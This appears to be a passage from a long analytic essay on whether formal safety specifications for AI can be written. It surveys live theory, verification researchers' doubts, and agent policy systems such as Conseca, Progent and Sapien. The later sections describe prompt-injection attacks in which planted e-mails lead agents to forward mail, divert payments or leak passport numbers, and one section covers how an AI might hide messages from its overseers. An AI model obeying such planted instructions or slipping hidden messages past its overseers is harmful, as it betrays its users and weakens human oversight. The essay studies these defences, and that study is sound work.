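This second half is ordinary generalization through parameters. Lorenzoni and Werning derive one formula that holds for any path of $f$ and $g$, and they describe most older stories about inflation as "special cases". More detailed models can explain why workers and firms want what they want, and economists can feed the results into the same equation. In a passage the group quotes, Lorenzoni and Werning call for a "wider and more adaptable framework", by which they mean a fixed framework that covers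 more cases.

The barter model does give the group some support. It has a different structure from the wage model, and the paper doesn't derive one from the other, but a reader can recognize the same idea in both. So an insight can be broader than any one formalism that expresses it, but this doesn't show that researchers can do without a shared formalism. Writing both models also took two economists who understood the idea well.

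Economists disagree about whether the insight is correct. In *Inflation is always and everywhere Not Conflict*, Hagedorn argues that the theory concerns relative prices, not the price level, and so leaves the rate of inflation indeterminate. Hagedorn adds that monetary or fiscal policy determines inflation in almost all models. The objection is possible because Lorenzoni and Werning committed themselves to particular equations. If they had published a theory-prompt instead, they could have answered any refutation of one formalism by generating another. Safety specifications need to be refutable in the same way, since critics must be able to show that a rule permits something it shouldn't.

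### Intuition after rigour

The group also draws evidence from how mathematicians think. Adiga, who builds software for live theory at Groundless, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on what Tao calls the post-rigorous stage, when mathematicians work mostly by intuition, "which is then translated (possibly incorrectly) into formal mathematical language". The group points out that this intuition has real technical content but is harder to share than a published proof, so it mostly stays with the people who have it. If AI could do the translating, a mathematician might share the intuition itself and let others formalize it as they need.

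Tao's description is good evidence that expert knowledge goes beyond formulas, but weaker evidence that someone else can translate that knowledge into formulas. The mathematicians he describes have already done years of rigorous work, which corrected many of their bad intuitions. They also translate their own ideas, so they can notice when a formula doesn't capture what they meant. In live theory, the translator and the practitioner may both be working from someone else's insight.

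Adiga compares this kind of intuition to that of the basketball player Steph Curry, who celebrates a shot before the ball has gone in. Curry soon sees whether he was right, and a failed proof can similarly expose a mathematician's bad intuition. But someone with a wrong intuition about what counts as harm might not find out for years.

### Concepts that resist a single definition

Live theory would have much less to offer if deception or harm had a good general definition, because AI could use that definition in every case. Farr and colleagues think such concepts are easy to point at but hard to define. They call them "family resemblances", the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for concepts whose instances resemble one another in overlapping ways without all sharing one feature. Adiga says deception doesn't even have reasonable contenders for a single definition. Under live theory, someone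 who studies a model's internals and someone who tests its behaviour would therefore each get a formalism suited to their work.

The lack of an agreed definition is some evidence that none exists, but people also failed for a long time to define concepts such as computability, which now have standard definitions. The candidate definition of harm from Dalrymple and colleagues is an intermediate case because its default depends on context. It supports the group's view that context matters, but it doesn't show whether the formula itself has to change with context.

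The philosopher David Chalmers suggests describing AI systems as having "quasi-beliefs" when their behaviour is consistent enough to interpret that way. In a comment on this suggestion, Sahil says he thinks it will mislead people, because an AI system may act as if it believed something in one context and quite differently in another. He compares quasi-belief to rationalization, which resembles reasoning without being a partial version of it. He proposes instead a separate concept of belief for each context, with its own account of what follows from it.

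This is sensible advice for safety, because a test that detects deception in conversation may miss it when a model is writing code. But the same reasoning applies to the translator. People who trust it because it formalized "deception" well in familiar cases are assuming its understanding will carry over to new ones, which is the kind of extrapolation Sahil warns against.

Without a common definition of harm, it is also harder to check whether a specification is faithful. If all harms shared some feature, a judge could check whether each local specification captured it. With only family resemblances, people would have to compare the specification with agreed examples, such as the courier who may have the address and the supervisor who shouldn't learn about the interview. Examples can expose a bad rule, but they cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

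### From theories to specifications

Sahil hopes readers won't take live theory to be "another word for autoformalization". He wants AI to work from ideas that aren't yet definite and to help create the definitions and models. This would still count as autoformalization in the broad sense of the term if it came with a validation criterion, which live theory doesn't yet have.

Farr and colleagues propose that people supply the basic insights about deception or power and guide their development, while AI adapts them to new settings rather than solving alignment by itself. They say that live theory may not be the only solution to the risks they describe. They leave the alignment problem itself to researchers in the near future, and hope to give them better ways of thinking about it.

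The published case for live theory is about how researchers share ideas. Sahil expects live theory to need new kinds of reliability, which could include proofs but would go beyond them, and he says these are still under investigation. He and Farr haven't extended live theory to writing formal safety specifications and passing them to a verifier. Conseca's policies for individual requests are closer to this, but they aren't based on live theory.

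Of the group's examples, building regulations come closest to a specification. A government could replace a detailed building code with an objective, such as that 90% of new houses should withstand a once-in-a-century natural disaster. Builders would use an AI model to check whether their plans were adequate for the area and to suggest improvements. This seems a reasonable use of AI, but the objective is itself a general specification, numerical and the same for everyone. The AI only works out what that objective requires of a particular house. The example would be a better model for safety if people could state an equally clear objective for harm or privacy.

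*Live Governance* goes further towards tailoring the rules themselves. Its main example is a history textbook that adapts to each student. The textbook's writer decides which constraints are essential, which can include having everyone in a class cover the same lessons, and leaves the rest open. This resembles a set of base rules with local specifications added, and it suggests that live theory doesn't require people to give up fixed rules altogether.

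The essay also considers the worry that people will lose common ground if everyone has a different version. It replies that readers of an identical text already understand it differently, and that AI could translate between their versions. That may be a good answer for textbooks, but in a legal dispute the two sides can at least argue about the same words before a judge. With personal versions of the law, they would first have to agree on which version applied, or which AI model should reconcile them.

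### A middle period of moderate AI

Live theory depends on the group's assumption that there will be a middle period when AI is cheap, fast and as widespread as the internet is now, but only moderately creative. Every researcher would have AI "math agents" that turned informal suggestions into valid mathematics almost instantly. Like graduate students, these agents would still need guidance about what is relevant or worth pursuing. The group doesn't expect this period to last and concedes that it could be quite short. Sahil accepts "slow takeoff", a gradual rise in AI's abilities, as a rough description of what he has in mind.

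By late 2026, AI had matched part of this description and far exceeded the rest. AI systems had proved famous open problems in mathematics, in some cases with hardly any human guidance, and had converted very long human proofs into computer-checked form. They are better at mathematics than the graduate-student-level assistants the group imagined, although their largest projects took days or weeks rather than milliseconds.

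This supports the third premise of the group's argument, but less than it might seem. A proof checker gives an AI system a clear signal of success, but there is no such signal for choosing a definition of harm, so a system that is good at proving theorems may not be equally good at writing faithful specifications. It is harder to measure whether current models have the judgement that the group expected people to supply.

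The group could reply that moderately capable models remain available alongside stronger ones. An organization could use a weaker, better-understood model as its translator and keep people in charge of the insights. That would preserve the conditions live theory assumes, at least for the translator. But the system bound by the rules might be much more capable than the model writing them, and it could find gaps the translator hadn't considered. Using an equally capable translator reduces this risk, but then people have to trust a powerful model to write the rules honestly. Comparing AI to background infrastructure, like electricity, leaves out the possibility that a translator has aims of its own.

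### Replies to readers

A reader on the forum where Sahil presented live theory questioned whether a lack of sensitivity to context is what makes AI dangerous. The reader wrote that a misaligned superintelligence would be extremely sensitive to context but would use this for its own goals. Sahil agreed that such an AI could do more harm by tailoring its actions to people, and wrote that a personalized torture chamber is probably a lot worse than a generic one. But he uses "sensitivity" to mean more than taking in information. In his sense, a system is sensitive to something only if the meaning of that thing leads the system to respond with care.

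This reply avoids the counterexample by building care into the definition, but it doesn't explain why cheap, adaptable AI would have that kind of sensitivity. The reader made the related point that someone can understand another person's idea of "good" perfectly and still do the opposite. Sahil had already said that he wants live theory to address how AI comes to internalize human values, and that later posts would build up to this. The distinction matters for a translator because it might understand a safety intention very well and still write an unfaithful specification.

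The same reader offered a more modest defence of the project. Much of AI safety took shape before anyone expected language models to arrive before superintelligence, so researchers may have paid too little attention to how these models could fill in or adapt informal definitions. Work on this could slightly improve the chances of success, even if people who want firmly principled methods remain sceptical. This is easier to defend than the idea that live theory replaces general theories, and it requires only that AI sometimes produces a useful definition that an expert can check.

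### Prototypes

Other readers asked for something more concrete, and the group has built several pieces of software. Groundless' *Research* page lists eight prototypes by about 20 people at AI Safety Camp 2025, a programme for new researchers, and three later projects. Adiga's Live Conversational Threads is the closest to the mechanism described above. It follows a research conversation, identifies its threads and how they relate, and lets participants mark ideas that seem promising. A language model can later turn a marked idea into a formalism for a particular use. For example, two people interested in deception could start from the same remark and get different formalisms.

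Adiga tried the tool with participants at two research retreats and has released an early version. He reports no measurements of how often the formalisms were correct or whether they helped anyone's research. He says he expects their "mathematical validity and quality to improve over time". A colleague, Jayson Amati, is working on a companion project, Live Discernment, about whether a formalism is relevant to the situation where someone uses it. This question is close to the problem of faithfulness, and Adiga considers it very important now that AI can produce formalisms so easily.

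The prototype therefore shows that software can carry out the steps of live theory, but not yet that the results are good. In a small first test, researchers could give the tool one theory-prompt about deception and have several people describe the same case in their own words. They would then check whether the resulting formalisms classified the same behaviours as deceptive, and whether the person who had the original insight agreed with those classifications.

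## Why verification researchers doubt that a specification is there to be written

Researchers who verify software for paying clients often find that nobody has formed an intention definite enough to formalize, and some doubt that AI can supply one. Supporters of a general specification and supporters of live theory both assume that people have such intentions.

### Difficult or merely expensive

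Mike Dodds, who left British academia in 2017 for Galois, a US contract research company, has worked on proofs for parsers, cryptography and protocols, among other things (*Proofs in the Wild*, talk, 2024). His essay *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless they receive a formally verified version of GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. Dodds thinks humanity would survive, because researchers have already verified one compiler and verifying another is "merely expensive". If the aliens asked for a verified web browser instead, he argues, nobody could begin, because nobody can say formally what a web browser is. He thinks there is reason to believe that, outside a few domains, no precise and coherent specification can be written.

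As a rule of thumb, he says, the most useful formal specifications often have five characteristics:

1. They are mathematically clean, so a fairly simple set of mathematical notions is enough to write them.
2. They are easy to reason about, by intuition or with software.
3. They are encapsulated: the system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
4. Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
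5. They are stable under change, so they need little revision when the system evolves.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels such as seL4 fit this description, and they are the success stories of formal verification. Dodds calls such systems a tiny and very unrepresentative niche. Jane Street, a trading firm, long thought verification could be worthwhile for a security-critical microkernel, where "the specifications are fairly clear", but not for most software, including its own most critical programs.

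Encapsulation is a problem for the e-mail assistant. Outgoing mail is a clear boundary, and the contacts formula describes what may cross it. But the harm happens beyond that boundary, when a supervisor reads about a job interview. A formula about harm would be closer to the intention, but it would have no such boundary.

### Questions that clients can't answer

Most systems have plenty of informal specifications. Dodds lists design documents, slide decks, tests, customer preferences and notes on napkins, all incomplete and none matching the others. When Galois asks a client for a specification, the client may hand over two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. If Galois then finds that the system doesn't match it, the client may say the difference doesn't matter, or that they changed that part six months ago.

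Writing a new specification with a client is also hard. Dodds asks whether it should allow some behaviour, and explains that allowing it would mean permitting a second behaviour too. The client hasn't thought about either one. Dodds doesn't blame the client. Engineers can build a working system without deciding what it should do in every case, and an informal document can be wrong but still useful to the people who read it.

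The PDF document format has also been hard to specify, although it looks like a much easier case because it has a well-maintained standard and about a billion devices can open it. Galois spent several years formalizing it in SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, and built a new language for the purpose. In a large collection of PDF files, some clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but for most of them, the researchers couldn't tell whether the file was good or bad. People tend to blame the PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader repairs faulty files. Each does it slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file in different ways. Galois's final specification neither described how real readers behave nor settled how they should behave.

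AI has done well on some other data formats. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate the prose standards of network protocols into a formal language. It has produced verified parsers for 20 standard formats, including those of DNS, which translates website names into addresses. PDF's greater complexity may explain part of the difference, but the contrast also fits Dodds's diagnosis that formalizing a format is feasible when its users agree on what it is.

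Dodds's claim that no coherent specification of PDF is possible may be slightly too strong. A specification that counted only files conforming tightly to the standard as PDFs would be coherent, but a reader built to enforce it would presumably reject most of the files in the collection. Similarly, it is easy to write a precise safety specification that forbids far too much.

### Trouble for both views

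The boundaries of "harm" are presumably even fuzzier than those of a file format, so the PDF case weakens the hope for one complete general specification. It is less of a problem for base rules, because a specification can apply very widely if it covers only one narrow kind of failure. Dodds's own example of a good specification is the programming language Rust's guarantee that a program will not cause memory errors, which applies to every safe Rust program, whatever the program is for.

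Local specifications avoid some of the trouble, because a purpose can settle questions that a standard leaves open. For example, a court archive could accept only files that two named PDF readers display identically, without having to define what a PDF is in general. People may also find it easier to judge one actual message than all possible messages.

But local specifications also have a problem when the client hasn't thought about a situation. As Dodds puts it, "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." Suppose the user's sister asks the assistant when the user will be home from a hospital appointment. The instruction not to share private information doesn't settle whether the assistant should answer, and the user has never considered the question. The translator has no intention to recover, but it will write a rule anyway, and that rule will look just as precise as one based on a real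 decision.

Local specifications also lack stability, the last of Dodds's five characteristics. He means stability when the system changes, but a local specification changes even when the system stays the same. He values a specification partly as a summary that people can examine instead of the system, and they can't use a million short-lived specifications that way.

Dodds was more hopeful about AI in an earlier essay, Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications*. He imagined an assistant that drafts several candidate specifications, checks that they are consistent, and then asks a human designer to choose between them or answer questions in ordinary language. He already thought that requirements are often contradictory or unwritten, and he called specification "a fundamentally human activity". The two essays are compatible, because choosing can help someone form an intention. But the person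 has to be present to respond. That is reasonable to expect of an engineer designing one system over several months, but a user whose assistant handles 100 messages a day will probably stop answering.

In the later essay he predicted that if AI made proofs easy to produce, engineers would quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Engineers haven't verified them all, but researchers now describe the obstacle he expected. In March 2026, Lahiri wrote that the problem was shifting from verification to a lack of specifications to verify against. *AuXSpec* (November 2026) says that specification becomes a more important barrier as AI gets better at writing code and proving it correct.

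### The user as the only authority

Engineers can test code against a specification, but they have nothing comparable to test the specification against. Lahiri concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. Passing a verifier doesn't show that a specification is right. In one part of their data, Amster and colleagues found that every specification they had labelled defective still passed.

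Because the user's attention is limited, Lahiri would direct it to the points where a misunderstanding is most likely. Several AI models can write code for the same request. Where their programs behave differently, the request was probably ambiguous, and the user can say which result is right. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped build, works this way. For the e-mail assistant, two translators might agree that the courier may have the address but disagree about the sister. The user would then only have to settle the question about the sister, and the answer would become a partial specification, in effect a single test case. Dodds also recommends test cases, because they are useful immediately and take a development team little effort.

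Lahiri assumes that the user has an answer, but Dodds's clients often had none. The method can still work if the question prompts the user to decide. It is more likely to fail when all the models make the same mistake. For example, both models might allow the message telling the supervisor about the interview, because the supervisor needs a reason for the absence, and then nobody would ask the user about it.

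Applying this to safety raises two further difficulties. First, Lahiri is concerned with honest mistakes, so starting with the likely ones makes sense, but a capable system looking for gaps in its rules will find the unlikely ones too. Second, the user of an e-mail assistant isn't the only person with a stake in what it does, since the inbox may contain a colleague's medical news. Still, a local specification, unlike a general one, has a single user to ask, even if that person shouldn't always have the last word.

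Lahiri also gives an argument for general specifications. A class invariant is a property that must always hold for a whole software module. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions, so people have much less to review. A few good base rules for an assistant might likewise replace many specifications for individual situations.

### The Dagstuhl seminar

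Researchers in software engineering and formal methods spent a week on these questions in September 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports that the participants couldn't agree on what a specification is. Some meant a description of expected behaviour, and others included nearly everything software developers produce, even code. They decided it was more useful to discuss the properties of a specification, such as whether it is formal or readable.

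Many researchers still agreed that specifications will be essential once AI writes much of the code. They thought unstructured prompts were a poor way to specify complex systems, but they also expected traditional methods to need rethinking because people work with AI informally and interactively. This supports a middle position in which people use AI to write specifications that are more structured than a sentence in ordinary language.

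A working group on language models at the seminar thought the models were good at explaining specifications and at offering several readings of an ambiguous requirement. It strongly rejected using them for verification, and wanted them as generators and collaborators "rather than judges". It also worried about bias when one model writes both the code and the specification. But another group listed AI judges among the promising approaches for tasks that have no conventional test of correctness. The seminar didn't settle whether an AI judge could approve local specifications, though the first group's view counts against using one.

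A third group discussed domain models, which describe the surroundings in which a system works. It thought AI could help experts, for instance by finding edge cases they had overlooked. But it said that building such models with AI was a bad idea for non-experts, because they can't properly evaluate the results. This is a difficulty for any scheme in which ordinary users approve local specifications. Few users can tell whether a formal rule covers their own correspondence, even though they know it better than anyone.

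Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the defence company Lockheed presented the most direct evidence. He asked both people and teams of AI agents to explore designs for adaptable search-and-rescue drones and turn informal requirements into increasingly formal ones. The agents produced documents with correct syntax, but they settled details too early, let errors of meaning spread, and gradually changed how they used concepts. Castillo-Effen calls the results "specifictions". The human designers kept reformulating the problem until its meaning was stable, and only then formalized it.

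These results were preliminary, and AI agents have become much more capable since, so they may well avoid some of the errors. But Castillo-Effen also questions whether formalization is translation at all, since the requirements may not contain the information that a formal specification needs. If so, an agent can get that information only by asking someone or making it up.

Alcino Cunha reported a large study of students learning to write formal specifications. When a student made a mistake, the software could show a counterexample or give another kind of hint. None of the hints improved retention, and only hints that pointed to the exact location of the error improved immediate performance. This is discouraging for ARIA's plan to help people audit specifications by showing them counterexamples, though trained auditors might use them better than students did.

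Ekaterina Komendantskaya was more optimistic. A neural network learns from data and comes without a specification, but engineers often know a limit that the whole system must stay within, such as the smallest safe distance between a car and an obstacle or the largest safe dose of a drug. A safety specification can therefore exist even when nobody could specify everything the network should do. This is a good reply to Dodds where the danger is physical and measurable, but it helps much less with privacy, which has no comparable limit to measure.

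### Dickson and the limits of the world model

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a critique of Guaranteed Safe AI and the related proposals by Tegmark and Omohundro. He gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of bugs in its own code. But in one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails. A proof about an AI system would similarly hold only for a simplified description of the world.

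Dickson thinks an adequate description is out of reach for the worst threats. He argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating the virus and a human body over a period of years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a body has about 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, even the specification is unclear, because a genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people. Zac Hatfield-Dodds said the DNA example would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

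Omohundro replied to both critics that in his and Tegmark's proposal, a biosafety board, not a machine, would decide which DNA is safe. The board would sign approved sequences cryptographically, and synthesizers would not make anything unsigned. "Make only signed sequences" is an excellent specification by Dodds's standards. It answers the biological objection because the formal specification doesn't have to define harm. The hardware only enforces the board's decisions. The approach doesn't extend to the e-mail assistant, because no board could approve its replies in advance.

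Another participant in the discussion asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. It is feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, but proving that it harms nothing else would require a description of everything else. Omohundro said in the same discussion that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. Engineers would then verify the database server itself, which is far more manageable than specifying the behaviour of every possible attacker. This sensibly narrows the problem, but it doesn't cover harm that bypasses verified systems.

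Omohundro also compared AI safety to bridge building. Engineers have precise rules for safe bridges, and software could prove that a design follows them. A reader objected that the rules work because engineers want the bridge to stay up, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow every rule and still bring it down. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practices probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and said a higher standard was necessary. Proving that a design follows existing rules is useful, but somebody still has to write rules that are good enough.

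Ammann replied to Dickson on behalf of Guaranteed Safe AI that a world model doesn't have to be exact. Let $T$ be the set of things that can really happen, $M$ the set that the world model allows, and $S$ the set that the specification accepts. Then

$$T\subseteq M\quad\text{and}\quad M\subseteq S\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\subseteq S$$

The verifier proves that $M\subseteq S$, while the modellers have to support $T\subseteq M$ with evidence. Adding possibilities to $M$ makes $T\subseteq M$ more likely to hold, but it also makes it harder to prove that everything in $M$ is acceptable.

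For viruses, Ammann suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting any that could help the virus enter a cell. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. The proposal is a good answer to the claim that researchers would have to simulate a whole body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson had mentioned another, in which someone uses gene editing to insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA.

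Ammann's reply doesn't recommend Guaranteed Safe AI for chatbots, because language is so open a domain that formally specifying safety seems intractable. It considers power grids and supply chains better candidates because scientists understand them well. Engineers would specify which states each system may enter, separately for each context, and the approach would become general through a workflow that produces many such applications. This resembles the case for local specifications, except that each specification would last as long as its application and people could audit it. Dickson and Ammann still disagree about physical systems, but neither expects a formal safety specification for a chatbot.

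### Moving the problem around

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintained Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users, objects more generally in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the Guaranteed Safe AI framework has only moved the problem of safety "around a bit". Its advocates now have to convince him that the world model is accurate enough. He likes formal verification as one method among several, but he would rather they spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and arguing directly about why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

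Omohundro replied that formal verification doesn't make safety easy, but that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a proof based on the wrong specification wouldn't make the system safe either. Ammann argues more convincingly that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit enough to inspect and monitor. Threat modelling also depends on somebody's list of harms. Moving a problem can be progress if it lets more people work on it.

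In response to Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea that would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee. That is a little unfair, since the guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and the monitor checks this. His stronger objection is that the case for feasibility relies on closed, well-understood domains, while the case for importance relies on the need for guarantees about current or near-future AI.

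Ammann says the approach is meant for AI that may be unsafe to talk to because it could exploit human psychology. A commenter asked how anyone would write a specification against that. One option is to limit what the AI can communicate, so that no such specification is needed. Ammann proposes this as a defence against hidden messages. The AI would have to prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists, so it could choose only whether to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. If the specification allowed 1,000 solutions, the choice among them could convey about 10 bits, and the partial specifications that Dodds and Lahiri recommend would usually allow many more solutions. Limiting the AI to one bit therefore requires a specification complete enough to allow only one solution, and Dodds doubts that most systems have a complete specification at all.

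## Do rules written for each task work better than standing rules?

Researchers have begun to test local specifications on AI agents, which act by calling tools such as "send e-mail" or "delete file". These specifications, known in the field as policies, limit the calls an agent may make. This is far narrower than forbidding harm, but an ordinary program can enforce the limit because a tool call has the clear boundary that Dodds looks for. Researchers can also compare policies written for one task with standing policies, which people set before they know the task.

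### How Conseca writes a policy

In a 2025 talk about Conseca, Tsai and Bagdasarian asked how to make agents "do no harm" and gave the example of e-mailing a medical result. Sending it to the user's doctor is presumably fine and sending it to their manager isn't, but the agent calls the same tool for both. Users who have to confirm every action get tired and grant too many permissions. Ideally, a personal security expert would write a policy for each task. Conseca uses a language model in place of the expert.

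This model, the translator, sees the user's request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and the "trusted context". In the prototype, that context includes e-mail addresses, mail categories, file names, the username and the date, but not the contents of e-mails and files. The translator then writes rules for each tool, with reasons. The agent, which can read everything, proposes one command at a time. If a command breaks the policy, the enforcing program refuses it and returns the written reason, so the agent can try something else. A developer can also ask the user to approve the policy before the agent starts.

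For Alice's urgent work e-mail, the exact patterns and reasons for sending a message were as follows:

| Argument | Pattern | Written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Contains "alice" | Alice is the current user |
| Recipient | Contains "@work.com" | The recipient must be on the list of work users |
| Subject | Contains "urgent" | The task is to answer urgent mail |

The recipient pattern allows more than its reason justifies, because it accepts any address at the company, even if it isn't on the list. It also accepts eve@work.com.example.net, which is outside the company, because the program looks for a match anywhere in the text. The subject pattern wrongly accepts "not urgent", and it wrongly rejects "URGENT" because it is case-sensitive. Nothing requires the recipient to have written to Alice.

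In the talk, Tsai and Bagdasarian showed a policy for another task, forwarding mail about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. It has the same three patterns, so the agent could forward the mail to anyone at the company. The translator may not have been given the name of the engineer on call, but the policy still lacks the most specific limit in the request, and such limits are the main reason to write a new policy for each task.

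### Twenty tasks and one planted e-mail

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on a computer they had filled with made-up files and mailboxes for ten users. They wrote 20 tasks, such as removing duplicate files and e-mailing a list of them, and ran each task five times under each of four policies. They also planted an e-mail with instructions for the agent to forward all mail about urgent security vulnerabilities to employee@work.com.

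| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Refused inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive standing policy (anything except deletion) | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive standing policy (no changes to anything) | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

Without a policy, the agent forwarded the mail even when the user had only asked it to categorize messages. With Conseca, it could forward the mail only when the user had asked it to do the tasks in urgent e-mails, in which case forwarding may well be appropriate. The agent therefore completed about as many tasks with Conseca as with the permissive policy and was safer against this one attack.

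The standing policies were very crude. The restrictive one was bound to score zero because every task required the agent to write something, and the permissive one put no limit on e-mail at all. An administrator could have written an intermediate rule, such as requiring the agent to ask the user before forwarding anything, which might have stopped the attack without hindering the agent much. The policy for Alice's urgent mail might not have stopped it. A message to employee@work.com with "urgent" in the subject line satisfies all three patterns, provided the agent sends it from Alice's account with the ordinary send command.

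Tsai and Bagdasarian call their results preliminary and say a proper evaluation needs data from real use. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old. A current model would probably complete more tasks and write better patterns.

### How much the translator may know

The translator would write better policies if it knew more, but anything it reads could contain an attacker's instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that even an e-mail address can be long enough to contain them. A developer might still trust the company's addresses if the company monitors them, and the translator could then limit the agent to myteam@work.com instead of the whole company.

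Some tasks can't be specified without reading untrusted text. If a user asks the agent to do whatever the manager's latest e-mail requests, the translator can't tell which tools the agent will need without reading the e-mail. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a task-specific policy written only once, at the start, can fall short because the agent may discover necessary details later.

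Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the translator revise the policy as the agent works. Let $P$ be the set of tool calls that the current policy permits, and $P'$ the set that a revised policy would permit. Progent applies the revision automatically if

$$P'\subseteq P$$

A solver, a program that decides logical questions, checks whether the revision would permit anything new. If it would, a person or an automatic rule must approve the revision, and developers choose which.

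Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has e-mailed. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that e-mail. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the translator proposes permitting three more tools, which someone has to approve. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the translator restricts posting to that name, which needs no approval. If one of the recent e-mails contains an instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger, obeying it would require another new permission. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, Slack, travel and banking tasks with planted instructions, only 6% of revisions needed approval.

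Results from an earlier version of Progent, which had no approval step, show why one is useful. With GPT-4o as translator, revisions raised the share of Slack tasks completed from 61.9% to 90.5% and lowered the success rate of attacks on banking tasks from 9.7% to 2.8%. But with four other models, including GPT-4o mini, revisions made attacks substantially more successful. The approval step limits such mistakes only if the person approving can recognise a bad request.

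### Better standing rules

Shi and colleagues also compared generated policies with competent standing ones on ASB, a benchmark in which an attacker can add a malicious tool to the agent's toolbox. Attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence and 3.9% with generated policies. No attacks succeeded under a hand-written rule that the agent may use only trusted tools, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence.

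The generated policies failed mostly because the malicious tools had names and descriptions much like those of legitimate ones. The developers knew which tools they had installed, so they didn't have to guess from the names. This knowledge is the same for every task, so a translator gains nothing by working it out again from each user's request. In another test, a standing rule barred an agent that queried health records from deleting the database or running arbitrary database commands. The rule blocked every attack and had little effect on normal work.

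Standing rules can also work well across varied tasks. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that compiles a written policy into a fixed set of rules for each of AgentDojo's four areas. With one agent model and no defence, attacks succeeded in 46.5% of banking cases and 70.5% of Slack cases. Under the fixed rules, the agent made no malicious call that changed anything in either area. Across all four areas and two agent models, only three such calls got through, all in travel. Shi and colleagues reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% by adding generated rules to a few standing ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the agents and the ways of counting attacks differ, but they don't suggest that generated rules are clearly better on this benchmark.

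The benchmark's count also misses some harm. Under the rules in *NOMOS*, attackers diverted payments to people the user had paid before. In nine workspace cases with one of the models, they also got files or messages deleted. In one of the three travel cases, the agent e-mailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had mentioned, which the written policy didn't forbid. Local specifications should be good at preventing this kind of harm. A user who asks for a summary of last month's spending doesn't need the agent to make payments, so a policy for that task can forbid all of them, even to people the user has paid before.

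This is an argument for combining base rules with local specifications. Tsai and Bagdasarian expect developers to combine Conseca with expert-written policies or user confirmation for high-risk actions, such as unlocking a door. *ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which one base rule blocks outgoing network actions that originate in planted text, whatever the task. AI can help revise the other policies, but the system deploys a revision only after a solver has shown that it preserves the base rules.

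### More precise local rules

Conseca checks one action at a time. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that a hijacked agent could predict the policy and propose a series of actions that each look harmless but together achieve an attacker's goal. Tsai and Bagdasarian had already acknowledged the general problem, giving the example of flooding an inbox with e-mails that would each be harmless alone.

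*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes both Conseca authors, deals with sequences of actions within a single task. Harm spread over several tasks is a separate problem. A Sapien policy can depend on what the agent has already done and read. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, then pay only Acme, and only an amount on the list. If the task depends on a document the user has pointed to, the policy leaves a gap that the translator fills after the agent fetches the document.

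They argue that a standing policy must either permit payments, which leaves the user open to theft, or forbid them, which prevents legitimate refunds. This makes standing policies look worse than they are, since a fixed rule can restrict payments to familiar people. A Sapien policy is still much tighter. If the user wants to refund somebody who sent money last week, it can limit both the recipient and the amount to what appears in last week's transactions.

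They tested the policies directly by assuming that an attacker had full control of the agent and checking whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. For comparison, they had a model write a simpler policy for each task, in the style of Conseca but listing only the permitted tools. On 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, these lists blocked 83–87% of attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien blocked 93–95%. They also wrote 212 attacks for Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, and aimed them at tools that the task itself requires. The lists blocked 32% of these attacks and Sapien blocked 65%.

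The extra precision only slightly reduced the number of tasks that agents completed. On AgentDojo, agents with Sapien completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without a policy. On a sample from Toolathlon, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy, and did slightly better than agents with tool lists. A translator that can only permit or forbid a whole tool often forbids one that the agent needs. In one case it forbade e-mail altogether, although the user's to-do list included a reply, whereas Sapien permitted a reply to the sender only.

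Tiffany and colleagues conclude that language models can provide strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". They show that a precise local specification is better than a crude one, but they didn't test a hand-written standing policy. On Toolathlon, Sapien took 148 seconds on average to write a policy, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548. A standing policy would avoid most of this delay.

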